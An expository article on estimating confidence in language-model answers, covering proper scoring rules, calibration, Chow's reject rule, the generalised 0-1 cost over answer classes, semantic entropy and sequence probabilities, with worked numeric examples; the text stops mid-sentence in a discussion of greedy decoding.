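# Measuring confidence in generated text without the full predictive distribution: sequence-level confidence and the generalised 0-1 cost

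## What a classifier reports and a text generator does not

A confidence estimate is a number given with an answer that states the probability that the answer is correct. Weather forecasters have issued such numbers for decades, and statisticians have studied how to grade them since the 1950s. Most of the theory assumes that a forecaster assigns probabilities to a known list of outcomes, such as rain and no rain. A classifier, which is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, fits this assumption well because it can output a probability for every label.

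A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, writes free text. Asked for the capital of Scotland, it may produce "Edinburgh", "It is Edinburgh." or a paragraph of history that includes the name. Nobody has a list of everything it might have written, and the user usually sees one answer and has to decide whether to rely on it. Much of the classical theory still applies without the full list of probabilities, because confidence is most commonly used to accept an answer or set it aside, which can be done without that list.

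### From probabilities to a decision

A classifier might sort medical scans under three labels: healthy, benign growth and malignant growth. For one scan, it outputs the vector q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). This vector is the full predictive distribution for that scan, which gives a probability for every possible label and sums to one.

Probabilities alone do not settle what to do. That takes a cost function C(y, d), which fixes the loss from making decision d when the true label is y. Since nobody knows the true label at the time, the sensible quantity to look at is the expected cost, which averages the loss over the labels and weights each by its probability:

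expected cost of d = q₁C(y₁, d) + q₂C(y₂, d) + q₃C(y₃, d)

The Bayes decision is the one with the lowest expected cost. The available decisions need not match the labels. Ferrer and Ramos (2024) point out in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that the decisions can include an option to abstain.

The simplest cost is the 0-1 cost, which is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for the right one. "Healthy" then has an expected cost of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, "benign" 0.7 and "malignant" 0.9. In general, the expected cost of choosing a label is the total probability of the other labels, which is one minus its own probability, so the Bayes decision is always the most probable label. The probability of that label, here 0.6, is the confidence, and its expected cost, here 0.4, is the uncertainty.

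Suppose instead that missing a malignant growth costs 10 and every other mistake still costs 1. "Healthy" now has an expected cost of 0.3 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.3, "benign" 1.6 and "malignant" 0.9. The Bayes decision becomes "malignant", the least probable of the three labels, and the uncertainty becomes 0.9, even though the classifier's output has not changed. Uncertainty in this sense depends on both the distribution and the cost, so it makes little sense to ask how uncertain a system is before saying what a mistake costs.

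*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) lists the uncertainty for each of three common costs. With the logarithmic and Brier costs, the decision is itself a set of probabilities, and the cost depends on how far those probabilities are from the actual outcome. For a single vector q, the three uncertainties are:

| Cost | Uncertainty | Value for (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Part of q needed |
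|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | entropy, −Σ qₖ log qₖ | 0.90 | all of it |
| Brier | 1 − Σ qₖ² | 0.54 | all of it |
| 0-1 | 1 − largest qₖ | 0.40 | one entry |

The last column shows why the 0-1 cost matters for generated text. Computing the 0-1 uncertainty requires only the probability of the answer the system gave, provided that answer is the most probable one, whereas computing entropy requires the probability of every possible answer.

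### What makes a probability a good one

A classifier can output any three numbers that sum to one, so there has to be some way of telling good probabilities from bad. The standard tool is the proper scoring rule. A scoring rule takes a stated probability and the actual outcome and returns a penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. A rule is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones, and strictly proper if nothing else does equally well. (Some authors flip the sign and speak of rewards, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, do.)

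Brier's own rule for a yes-or-no event is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, an honest forecast and an exaggerated one fare like this:

- State 0.7: expected penalty 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21
- State 0.9: expected penalty 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25

Stating the true probability therefore gives the lowest average penalty. This would not hold under the equally natural-looking penalty |p − y|, where stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.42 and stating 1.0 gives only 0.30. The logarithmic score, −log p for the outcome that occurred, is also strictly proper but much harsher, since the penalty is infinite if an event occurs that the forecaster had declared impossible. The 0-1 cost is proper but not strictly so, as Hofman and colleagues note. A classifier that gives (0.6, 0.3,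 0.1) and one that gives (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) choose the same label, so they have the same 0-1 cost, whichever vector is nearer the truth. An error rate therefore doesn't measure the quality of the probabilities beyond the choice they led to.

A proper score depends on two separate properties. One is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. If a system assigns a confidence of 0.8 to each of a hundred answers and 80 are right, it is calibrated at that level; if only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 0.2.

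Discrimination is how well a confidence score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This equals the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. If two correct answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving every confidence leaves the AUROC at 0.75, although the halved numbers mean something different as probabilities.

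Neither property is enough alone. Ferrer and Ramos give the example of a system that ignores its input and always outputs the overall label frequencies, which makes it perfectly calibrated but useless. They argue that calibration measures should play no part in judging a finished system and should only help diagnose one under development, where a simple correction fitted on held-out data often fixes the miscalibration. A small calculation supports them, although a large literature treats calibration as a condition of safe use. Suppose system A states a confidence of 0.6 on every answer and is right 60% of the time. System B states 0.9 on half of its answers, all of them right, and 0.3 on the other half, of which 20% are right. A is perfectly calibrated and B is off by 0.1 at both levels, yet the average Brier penalty is 0.24 for A and 0.09 for B, and users would prefer B. Calibration still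 matters in practice when someone applies a fixed threshold to the stated confidence, which this comparison does not show.

### How a language model builds a string

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. The program picks one token, appends it, and repeats until it picks a special end token. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) represents this process as a tree. The root is the empty text, each branch adds one token and is labelled with that token's probability, and a finished answer is a path from the root to an end token.

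The probability of one exact string is the product of the probabilities along its path. For a question x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

This product is the sequence probability. Suppose the model answers the question about Scotland and gives "It" a probability of 0.4 as the first token, then "is" 0.9, "Edinburgh" 0.95 and the end marker 0.9. The sequence probability of "It is Edinburgh" is then 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.31. Calculating it takes little extra computation, because the model already computed each factor when it generated the answer.

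The factors in a sequence probability depend on the program's settings as well as on the model. One such setting, temperature, sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each token is picked. Herbold and Lemmerich observe that changing the temperature amounts to using a different language model, so a sequence probability means little unless the temperature is known.

Computing the probability of every possible string is infeasible because a vocabulary of V tokens gives V to the power T strings of T tokens. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, put the vocabularies of modern models at well over 100,000 tokens. At 100,000, there are 10²⁵ strings of just five tokens, and a computer that scored a billion of them per second would need about 300 million years. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish with next to no probability,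 so a small sample can still find where most of the probability lies. But a sample gives only an estimate of the distribution, not the complete vector q that a three-label classifier outputs.

### What exactly is missing

It is common to say that language models "lack" a predictive distribution, but this runs together several gaps that can occur separately.

Multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions come with a list of possible answers, but open questions do not. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, consider it impossible to write down such a list for most uses of text generators.

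Even when the list of answers is known, the total probability of each answer may be unknown. In the example above, if "Edinburgh" has a first-token probability of 0.3 and the end marker follows with probability 0.9, the sequence probability of "Edinburgh" alone is 0.27. Adding the 0.31 for "It is Edinburgh" gives 0.58, and longer sentences that begin with "The capital" would add more. The model hardly ever names another city, yet no single string has a probability above 0.31. Someone who treats the probability of one string as the confidence in the answer will conclude that the model is more likely wrong than right.

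If a company runs the model on its own computers and returns only text, the user has no token probabilities to multiply to get the probability of the whole sequence.

People use three substitutes for the full predictive distribution. If token probabilities are available, the user can use the answer's sequence probability in place of its total probability. The user can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, which requires only being able to rerun the model and tell when two answers agree. Finally, the user can ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct.

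All three face a problem that more exact calculation would not remove. A classifier's probabilities are designed to be probabilities of the true label, whereas a language model's token probabilities describe what the model is likely to write. Aichberger and colleagues note, for example, that a model trained on consistent but inaccurate text can repeat an error with very little uncertainty. Even a complete table of string probabilities would therefore have to be checked against right and wrong answers, like any other candidate measure of confidence.

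### Accepting or rejecting one answer

In practice, a system returns a candidate answer and an uncertainty. The user, who may be a person or another program, either accepts the answer or rejects it and does something else, such as looking up the answer elsewhere or passing the case to an expert.

The theory of this choice is older than most of computing. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, was working on machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Smudged ink made some characters ambiguous, and a misread digit on a cheque could do more harm than an unread one. Chow's paper, which Ashok Agrawala reprinted in the collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), therefore treated rejection as one more decision alongside the characters, with a cost of its own. In the simplest version there are three costs: w_c for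 a correct reading, w_r for a rejection and w_m for a misreading, with w_c the smallest and w_m the largest. If the most probable character has probability p, reading it has an expected cost of p·w_c + (1 − p)·w_m. This is no more than w_r exactly when

p ≥ (w_m − w_r) / (w_m − w_c)

So the machine should accept the most probable character if its probability reaches a threshold, and reject otherwise. Chow also proved that, for any given share of rejected characters, no other rule makes fewer errors.

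With the 0-1 cost, w_c is 0, w_m is 1, and the fixed cost of rejecting the candidate answer is γ, so the threshold becomes 1 − γ. A user for whom one wrong answer is as bad as ten rejections has γ = 0.1 and should accept only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9. A user with γ = 0.5 should accept any answer that is at least as likely to be right as wrong. At γ = 1, a rejection is as bad as an error, so there is never a reason to reject.

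Estienne and colleagues state the rule for any cost of the candidate answer, and their proof shows why the full vector q drops out. Rejecting costs γ whatever the truth is, so its expected cost is γ for every q. Accepting has the expected cost of whichever answer the user accepts, and the lowest value this can take is, by definition, the uncertainty u. The best overall decision is whichever of the two is smaller:

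accept the Bayes answer if u ≤ γ, reject it if u > γ

The other entries of q affect the decision only through u. For the scan with q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the plain 0-1 cost, u is 0.4. A user with γ = 0.5 accepts "healthy" and a user with γ = 0.3 rejects it. Both decisions would be the same if q were (0.6, 0.4, 0) or (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). A system that returns only its answer and u therefore gives these users all they need to decide, whether there are three possible answers or 10²⁵.

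Entropy is a popular measure of uncertainty, but it can mislead here. The entropy of q = (0.5, 0.5, 0) is 0.69 and that of q = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is 0.95, so by entropy the second case is more uncertain. Yet the best answer is right with probability 0.5 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. A user with γ = 0.45 should reject the first and accept the second, and no cut-off on entropy can produce that result. Hofman and colleagues likewise conclude that in selective prediction, which means answering some cases and declining others, the uncertainty measure should be derived from the same cost that applies to the user's decisions.

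The confidence must also be calibrated, so that about 90% of answers given a confidence of 0.9 are right. Suppose only 70% are. A user with γ = 0.2 compares the stated uncertainty of 0.1 with 0.2 and accepts, at a true expected cost of 0.3, when rejecting would have cost 0.2. This can happen even if the system ranks its answers well, because the threshold 1 − γ applies to the confidence value itself. A user who has a set of answers already marked right or wrong can use a good ranking to find a working threshold by trial. Estienne and colleagues concede that such a user may not need confidences that can be read as probabilities, but most people who ask a chatbot a question have no such set.

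Chow's machine chose from a short alphabet known in advance, an advantage that a text generator lacks. Its decision depended on a single probability, but it obtained that probability by comparing the leading character with a weighted sum over the whole alphabet. Each character also had only one name, whereas a correct answer in generated text can be worded in countless ways. The probability to compare with 1 − γ is therefore the total for all wordings that have the same meaning.

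## Counting differently worded answers as one: the generalised 0-1 cost

If the plain 0-1 cost used strings as labels and the answer key contained "Paris", the answer "It's Paris" would count as an error. Estienne and colleagues avoid this by using classes of answers as labels. Each class contains every wording that gives the same answer to the question, while the decisions are still individual strings.

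### The definition and the best answer

Write y for the correct answer class, d for the candidate answer and ŷ(d) for the class that d belongs to. The generalised 0-1 cost is

C(y, d) = 0 if ŷ(d) = y, and 1 otherwise

Any number of strings can belong to the correct class, and each has a cost of 0. The average cost over a set of test questions is the error rate, the share of answers that are wrong.

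The best answer follows by the same steps as for a classifier. Let qₖ be the probability that class k is the correct one. The candidate d costs 0 if its own class is correct and 1 if any other class is, so

expected cost of d = Σₖ qₖ C(yₖ, d) = 1 − (probability of the class ŷ(d))

The expected cost is lowest when d belongs to the most probable class. The Bayes decision is therefore any string in that class, and the uncertainty is one minus the class's probability. The cost is the same for a single word and a full sentence that contains it, so a user who cares about brevity needs a different cost.

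The sum runs over all classes, but nobody has to list them. A marker only has to decide whether the candidate is right, and a user deciding whether to accept the candidate only needs the probability of its class.

That probability has to come from somewhere. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, define the class probability as the sum of the sequence probabilities of all strings in the class:

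p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), over all strings s in class c

Using this sum as q treats the probability that the model writes an answer as the probability that the answer is true. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, note that methods based on repeated sampling usually make this assumption implicitly. The examples below also make it, to keep the arithmetic simple.

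### The capital of Australia

Suppose that a model, asked for the capital of Australia, can generate only six strings:

| String | Sequence probability | Answer class | Class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.22 | Canberra | 0.55 |
| "It is Canberra." | 0.18 | Canberra | 0.55 |
| "The capital is Canberra." | 0.15 | Canberra | 0.55 |
| "Sydney" | 0.30 | Sydney | 0.35 |
| "It is Sydney." | 0.05 | Sydney | 0.35 |
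| "Melbourne" | 0.10 | Melbourne | 0.10 |

Canberra is the most likely class, but its probability is spread over three wordings. Nearly all of Sydney's probability is on one wording, so "Sydney" is the most likely string, and a program that returns the most likely string gives the wrong city.

A system that works with strings returns "Sydney" with an uncertainty of 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, and a user with γ = 0.5 rejects it at a cost of 0.5. A system that works with classes returns one of the Canberra wordings with an uncertainty of 0.45. The same user accepts this answer at an expected cost of 0.45, slightly less than the cost of rejecting it.

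Both the answer and its confidence have to come from the classes. If the system returns "Canberra" but reports its sequence probability of 0.22, the uncertainty is 0.78 and the user still rejects the answer. It is more dangerous for the system to return "Sydney" because it is the most likely string but report 0.55, the probability of the largest class, since the user would then accept an answer with an expected cost of 0.65. Estienne and colleagues therefore specify that the confidence must be the probability of the class containing the candidate answer.

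Lowering the acceptance threshold does not make up for the low sequence probabilities, because the number of common wordings differs from question to question. Suppose a second question asks for a year, and the model's most likely answer is a bare number with probability 0.40 and no alternative wording. The user with γ = 0.5 should accept "Canberra", whose class has a probability of 0.55, and reject the year. But their sequence probabilities are 0.22 and 0.40, so if the threshold is low enough for "Canberra" to pass, the year passes too.

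### Entropy over meanings

The logarithmic cost can be carried over to answer classes in the same way. The decision is now a set of probabilities r, one for each class, and the cost is −log rₖ if class k turns out to be correct. The expected cost, −Σ qₖ log rₖ, is lowest when r equals q, and what remains is −Σ qₖ log qₖ, the entropy over classes. Kuhn and colleagues had already introduced this quantity under the name semantic entropy:

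SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), over all classes c

In the Australian example, the semantic entropy is 0.93 nats (units of entropy with natural logarithms), while the entropy over the six strings is 1.67 nats. The difference of 0.74 nats is the average entropy of the wording once the city is fixed. It measures only the model's uncertainty about how to phrase an answer, which the user has no reason to worry about.

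Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the same point with two imaginary models asked for the capital of France. The first assigns probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "Rome" and 0.1 to "London". The second assigns 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The string entropy is 0.94 for both models, although the second assigns a total probability of 0.9 to Paris. The semantic entropy is 0.94 for the first and 0.33 for the second.

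Experiments broadly support the change from strings to meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested entropy over strings and entropy over meanings (semantic entropy) as predictors of wrong answers on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over strings. Estienne and colleagues offer their derivation as a theoretical explanation for results of this kind. The experiment doesn't test the derivation in isolation, since the string entropy was also adjusted for length, and the answers were whole sentences, which can be worded in many ways.

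Grouping answers by meaning can stop helping when the answers are short. *Anchor and Check* (2026) reports that, on two sets of trivia and search questions, replacing near-exact text matching with grouping by meaning lowered the AUROC of every method based on agreement between answers by 1.1 to 2.6 points. In an audit of 200 pairs that the grouping program had merged, 8% clearly should not have been merged. Answers of only a word or two vary little in wording, so the harm from grouping mistakes can outweigh the benefit.

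Like entropy over a classifier's labels, semantic entropy is unsuitable for a user who only wants to accept or reject an answer, because it describes the question as a whole and does not depend on which answer the system returned. For example, the semantic entropy is 0.93 whether the system answers "Canberra", which has a class probability of 0.55, or "Sydney", which has 0.35.

### When sameness is not transitive

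The derivation requires every string to belong to exactly one class, which holds only if "gives the same answer as" is an equivalence relation. Every answer must be the same as itself, and if A is the same as B, then B must be the same as A. Transitivity, the property that tends to fail in practice, requires that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C.

Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as the same if each entails the other, meaning that whenever one is true, the other must be too. They compare each answer together with the question, because "Paris" on its own asserts nothing. Two-way entailment is transitive, so if answer A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. But a program that estimates entailment assesses each pair separately, so it can accept the first two matches and reject the third. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification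 and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, raise this as a practical objection to the whole approach.

A looser test of sameness can break transitivity even if every verdict is accurate. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when BSkyB, a British broadcaster, launched its digital service. Some of the model's answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so two-way entailment put them in separate classes and the model looked uncertain. In a different experiment, the same researchers counted two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This test would match "1998" with both "1 October 1998" and "3 December 1998", even though the two full dates contradict each other.

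The usual grouping procedure conceals such conflicts. It takes the answers one at a time, compares each with the first member of every existing class, and opens a new class if none matches. Suppose the model gives "1998" with probability 0.40, "1 October 1998" with 0.35 and "3 December 1998" with 0.25. Under the looser test, the largest class depends on which answer the program happens to take first:

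- "1998" first: both dates join it, and the uncertainty is 0.
- "1 October 1998" first: "1998" joins it, and the uncertainty is 0.25.
- "3 December 1998" first: "1998" joins it, and the uncertainty is 0.35.

A user with γ = 0.3 would accept the answer in the first two cases and reject it in the third, even though the model and the pairwise verdicts are the same in all three.

One fix is to merge all answers connected by a chain of matches. The order then no longer matters, but the two contradictory dates always share a class. Another is to show a language model all the answers at once and ask it to sort them into groups, so that each answer ends up in one class. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, uses this method and notes that several valid groupings may exist, depending on phrasing and level of abstraction. For example, it instructs the model to group answers that recommend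 the same drug or the same class of drug, and to separate answers that recommend different drugs. Ibuprofen and naproxen are different drugs of the same class, so the instructions support both grouping and separating them.

More careful instructions would settle that case, but the right level of detail depends on what the user needs the answer for. Broader classes contain more strings and so have higher probabilities. A model can be 95% sure of the year and 60% sure of the day, and both figures can be accurate. The person who computes the confidence and the person who marks the answers need to use the same standard of sameness. If the marker accepts the year alone but the grouping program treats the year and the full date as different answers, the stated confidence is the probability of a different event from the one the marker is judging.

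For some tasks, sameness of meaning is the wrong standard. Wang and Holmes give the example of style transfer, in which the user asks for a text in a different style. A formal and an informal version may mean the same thing, but only one is what the user asked for.

### Questions with more than one right answer

Matta and colleagues explicitly assume that all correct answers to a question belong to a single class, an assumption others leave implicit. It lets the class probabilities sum to one. A request such as "Name a moon of Jupiter" breaks the assumption. Suppose a model answers Io, Europa, Ganymede or Callisto with a probability of 0.25 each. The formula gives an uncertainty of 0.75, so a user with γ = 0.5 rejects the answer, even though all four answers are correct.

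Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025) point out in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation* that a model may spread its probability over many answers because they are all valid. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) reports this effect in Llama 3.1 70B, whose accuracy rose with the number of correct answers while its confidence fell under most methods of estimating it.

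The definition is easy to extend. Let A be the set of all correct classes, and let the cost be 0 if the candidate's class is in A and 1 otherwise. The expected cost of d is then

1 − P(ŷ(d) is in A)

The best answer is the one most likely to be in the set, and the rule for accepting it does not change. Each of the four moons now has a confidence of 1, so the four confidences sum to 4. Class probabilities can no longer supply these confidences, because the probabilities of everything a model might write sum to 1. The system needs another way to estimate whether each answer is correct, such as asking the model about that answer alone.

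If the question asks for a complete list, a marker can treat the whole list as one answer and ignore the order of the items. This leaves a single correct class again, but a list with one item missing gets the same cost as one that is entirely made up. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) instead uses a cost suited to each task, including questions with several answers, and takes the lowest expected cost as the uncertainty. On most of its tasks, this uncertainty predicted the quality of the best answer at least about as well as the alternatives did.

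Ambiguous questions need different treatment, because the person asking usually has one reading in mind. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) includes a question about how many levels Pac-Man has. One valid answer is 256, the total, and another is 21, the number before the difficulty stops increasing. If the marker accepts either number, the question just has two right answers. On one of that study's question sets, the ambiguous questions were the easy ones, because both yes and no counted as correct.

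If only the reading that the asker intended counts, the confidence should be an average over the possible readings:

P(d is correct) = Σ P(reading) × P(d is correct, given that reading)

Suppose 60% of people who ask the question want the total, and the model gives the right number for each reading. "256" should then have a confidence of 0.6 and "21" a confidence of 0.4, regardless of how often the model writes each. A reply that gave both numbers and explained them could satisfy everyone. A class probability can be far from these confidences. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models tend to choose one reading of an ambiguous question, and that their measured uncertainty was lower on ambiguous questions than on questions they answered wrongly.

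*Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) uses an average of this kind to choose a tutoring system's replies when it is unclear which teaching strategy fits the situation. The method requires a finite list of possibilities with a probability for each, which may be realistic for a handful of teaching strategies. For an arbitrary question to a chatbot, somebody would first have to work out what the question could mean. The generalised 0-1 cost was attractive largely because it needed no such list.

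### Answers that are partly right

An all-or-nothing cost suits the name of a city but not a page of text. Suppose a biography contains ten claims, each independently right with probability 0.95. All ten are right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. A user with γ = 0.3 would reject the biography, although its expected number of errors is only 0.5. With fifty claims, the probability that all are right drops to about 0.08.

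Grouping by meaning also fails for long answers. Wang and Holmes describe a model that is certain of its answer and of many supporting facts, but mentions different facts each time. Hardly any two responses entail each other, so the semantic uncertainty is as high as if the model had no idea of the answer. Suppose there are ten supporting facts and each response mentions two of them. If all 45 possible pairs are equally likely, each class has a probability of about 0.02 and the semantic entropy is 3.8 nats.

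#### Splitting the text into claims

Farquhar and colleagues split long text into separate claims. They had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people, used a language model to break these into 150 factual claims, and found by hand that 45 were false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim could answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. Simply regenerating each sentence and comparing the versions would not have worked, because one might describe the person's family and the next their profession. The researchers computed the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the six questions. This average separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was likely to be true. The researchers attribute most of the errors to questions that missed the point of the claim.

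Splitting a text into claims changes the measure from whether the whole text is right to what share of its claims is wrong. If each claim has a calibrated confidence, which an average entropy is not, the expected share of wrong claims is the average of one minus each confidence, whether or not errors tend to occur together.

The probability that the whole text is right cannot be calculated in the same way, because it also depends on whether errors tend to occur together. In the example with ten claims, it is 0.60 if the errors are independent and 0.95 if the claims are always all right or all wrong. A lawyer who needs a filing with no false citations therefore learns less from the separate confidences than a reader who can tolerate a few mistakes. An average over claims also gives trivial and serious errors the same weight. It ignores omissions too, so a biography with one safe claim scores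 better than a full and mostly accurate one.

#### Grading the similarity

Wang and Holmes drop the classes and let the cost vary by degree. They start from a similarity score between a response d and a possible correct response y, and turn it into a cost r(d, y) that falls as the similarity rises. The system returns the response with the lowest expected cost, and that lowest value is the uncertainty:

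u(x) = the minimum over d of the expected value of r(d, y), with y drawn from the model's distribution

The generalised 0-1 cost is the special case in which r is 0 for two strings in the same class and 1 otherwise. If the answers are numbers and r is the squared error, the same formula gives the variance. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, lists entailment, grades from a language model, and the closeness of two sentences after conversion to vectors of numbers as possible sources of the similarity score.

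Because there are no classes, the comparison does not need to be transitive. For the BSkyB dates, let the cost be 1 between two different full dates and 0.5 between a full date and the year alone. The expected costs are:

- "1998": 0.5 × (0.35 + 0.25) = 0.30
- "1 October 1998": 0.5 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.25 = 0.45
- "3 December 1998": 0.5 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.35 = 0.55

The system returns "1998" with an uncertainty of 0.30, regardless of the order of the answers. It chooses this answer, the vaguest of the three, because it is fairly close to both of the others. This may be sensibly cautious or unhelpfully vague, depending on what the user wanted.

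The result also depends heavily on the designer's choice of 0.5 as the cost between a full date and the year. If that cost is 0.2 instead, the uncertainty of "1998" falls to 0.12, and a user with γ = 0.2 accepts an answer that they would otherwise have rejected. The 0.12 is an expected cost on the designer's scale, not a 12% chance of being wrong, and the user has to express the cost of a rejection on the same scale.

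Calibration can still be tested on that scale. Among answers with a stated uncertainty of 0.12, the actual cost should average 0.12. Wang and Holmes average the absolute gap between stated uncertainty and actual cost over all levels of uncertainty. This requires a reference answer for each question, but nobody has to judge outputs as right or wrong, so it works for tasks such as translation, where few outputs are simply correct or incorrect. For translations from English into Kurdish and Tamil, scoring similarity by overlap in character sequences, they found an average gap of 0.083 for GPT-4o and 0.303 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

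They also tested the method on five sets of questions, using a language model to grade the similarity. The method's uncertainties were generally better calibrated than those from asking the models about their own answers, except on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common human misconceptions. The comparison somewhat favoured their method, because only it used the similarity grades that also determined the final cost. Wang and Holmes caution that their measure will not always beat cruder scores, particularly if the model's probabilities are badly miscalibrated.

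## Confidence from the token probabilities of one answer

A system that has written an answer already has the sequence probability of the string it wrote, which is one term of that answer's class probability. Sequence probability is therefore the available measure of confidence that takes the least computation.

### The calculation and what it bounds

The procedure has three steps:

1. Generate the answer by greedy decoding, which means picking the most probable token at every step.
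2. Take the natural logarithm of each chosen token's probability, including that of the end marker.
3. Add the logarithms and exponentiate the total.

If the tokens of a short answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, their logarithms are −0.11, −0.22 and −0.05. These add up to −0.38, and the exponential of that is 0.68. Multiplying the probabilities directly gives the same number, but over a long answer the product can become too small for a computer to store. The probabilities should be taken before any temperature adjustment, because greedy decoding is equivalent to a temperature of zero, at which every chosen token, and therefore every answer, has an adjusted probability of 1.

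The result can never exceed the class probability, because it is one term in a sum that has no negative terms. For a string s in class c,

p(s | x) = p(c | x) × p(s | c, x)

The last factor is the share of the class's probability that falls on this wording. If a class has m equally likely wordings, the share is 1/m. A class probability of 0.9 then gives a sequence probability of 0.9 with one possible wording, 0.3 with three and 0.09 with ten.

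Because the sequence probability is only a lower bound on the class probability, it can justify accepting an answer but not rejecting one. A user with γ = 0.3 wants a confidence of at least 0.7. If the sequence probability is 0.75, the class probability is at least 0.75, and the user can accept the answer, provided that class probabilities are calibrated for this model. If the sequence probability is 0.09, the class probability could be anything from 0.09 to 1.

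### Length

Each extra token multiplies the sequence probability by a number that is at most 1. Three tokens with probability 0.95 each give a sequence probability of 0.86, while twelve give 0.54. The twelve tokens may be a full sentence that gives the same answer as the three, in which case the lower probability reflects the wording rather than greater doubt about the fact.

A common remedy is to divide the sum of the logarithms by the number of tokens T before exponentiating:

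length-normalised value = exp( (1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so it is 0.95 for both answers, but it is no longer the probability of anything. Suppose a model chooses evenly among four two-token answers, and every token has a probability of 0.5. The sequence probabilities are 0.25 each and add up to 1, while the length-normalised values are 0.5 each and add up to 2. Comparing a length-normalised value with 1 − γ therefore applies a threshold for whole answers to the probability of a typical token.

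Other ways of rescaling have similar problems. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) turns the negative log-probability into a score between 0 and 1 after cutting off values beyond the 98th percentile of the test set. The score for one answer therefore depends partly on which other questions are in the test set.

Normalising can also hide low confidence in the one token that matters. Suppose a model gives a year as a single token with probability 0.3, and gives the same year in a sentence with eleven other tokens at 0.99 each. The sequence probability hardly changes, from 0.30 to 0.27, but the length-normalised value rises from 0.30 to 0.90. Normalising lowered the AUROC in all 18 of Aichberger and colleagues' test settings, which they attribute to this dilution. The loss was at most 0.015 for short phrases but between 0.023 and 0.120 for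 full sentences, which normalising is supposed to help.

In *TRACE*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared the plain sequence probability with its normalised version on four question sets, using the model Qwen2.5-7B. The plain version had an average AUROC of 0.758 and the normalised version 0.719. Most of the gap came from one multilingual question set, where the figures were 0.812 and 0.694. The two scores tied on a question set about common misconceptions.

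A smaller study, in which people marked the answers, was less conclusive. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, compared seven scores across four models and three groups of 100 questions. The plain sequence probability had the highest AUROC in one of the twelve combinations and the normalised version in two. With only 100 answers per combination, the ranking of scores with similar AUROCs is partly due to chance, but the study gives no reason to expect either version to be consistently better than the other.

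### The case for the likeliest string

Researchers used sequence probability as a rough baseline for years before anyone justified it. Aichberger and colleagues supply a justification from proper scoring rules. They define a model's uncertainty as the expected penalty when the outcomes are strings drawn from the model itself. As with a classifier's labels, the logarithmic score makes this penalty an entropy, and the zero-one score makes it one minus the probability of the likeliest string, y*:

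1 − p(y* | x)

The full derivation includes a second term for uncertainty about the model's parameters. The researchers omit it, as does most work in the field, because computing it would require averaging over every plausible version of the model. They then replace 1 − p(y* | x) with −log p(y* | x), which ranks questions in the same order and avoids very small numbers.

Finding y* exactly would mean searching through every string, so G-NLL (greedy negative log-likelihood) scores the greedy answer instead. Greedy decoding can miss the most likely string. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, the text splits almost evenly three ways, so no string that starts with A has a probability much above 0.2. After B, one continuation has probability 0.95, which gives that string a probability of 0.38. Greedy decoding misses this string because it picks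 A first.

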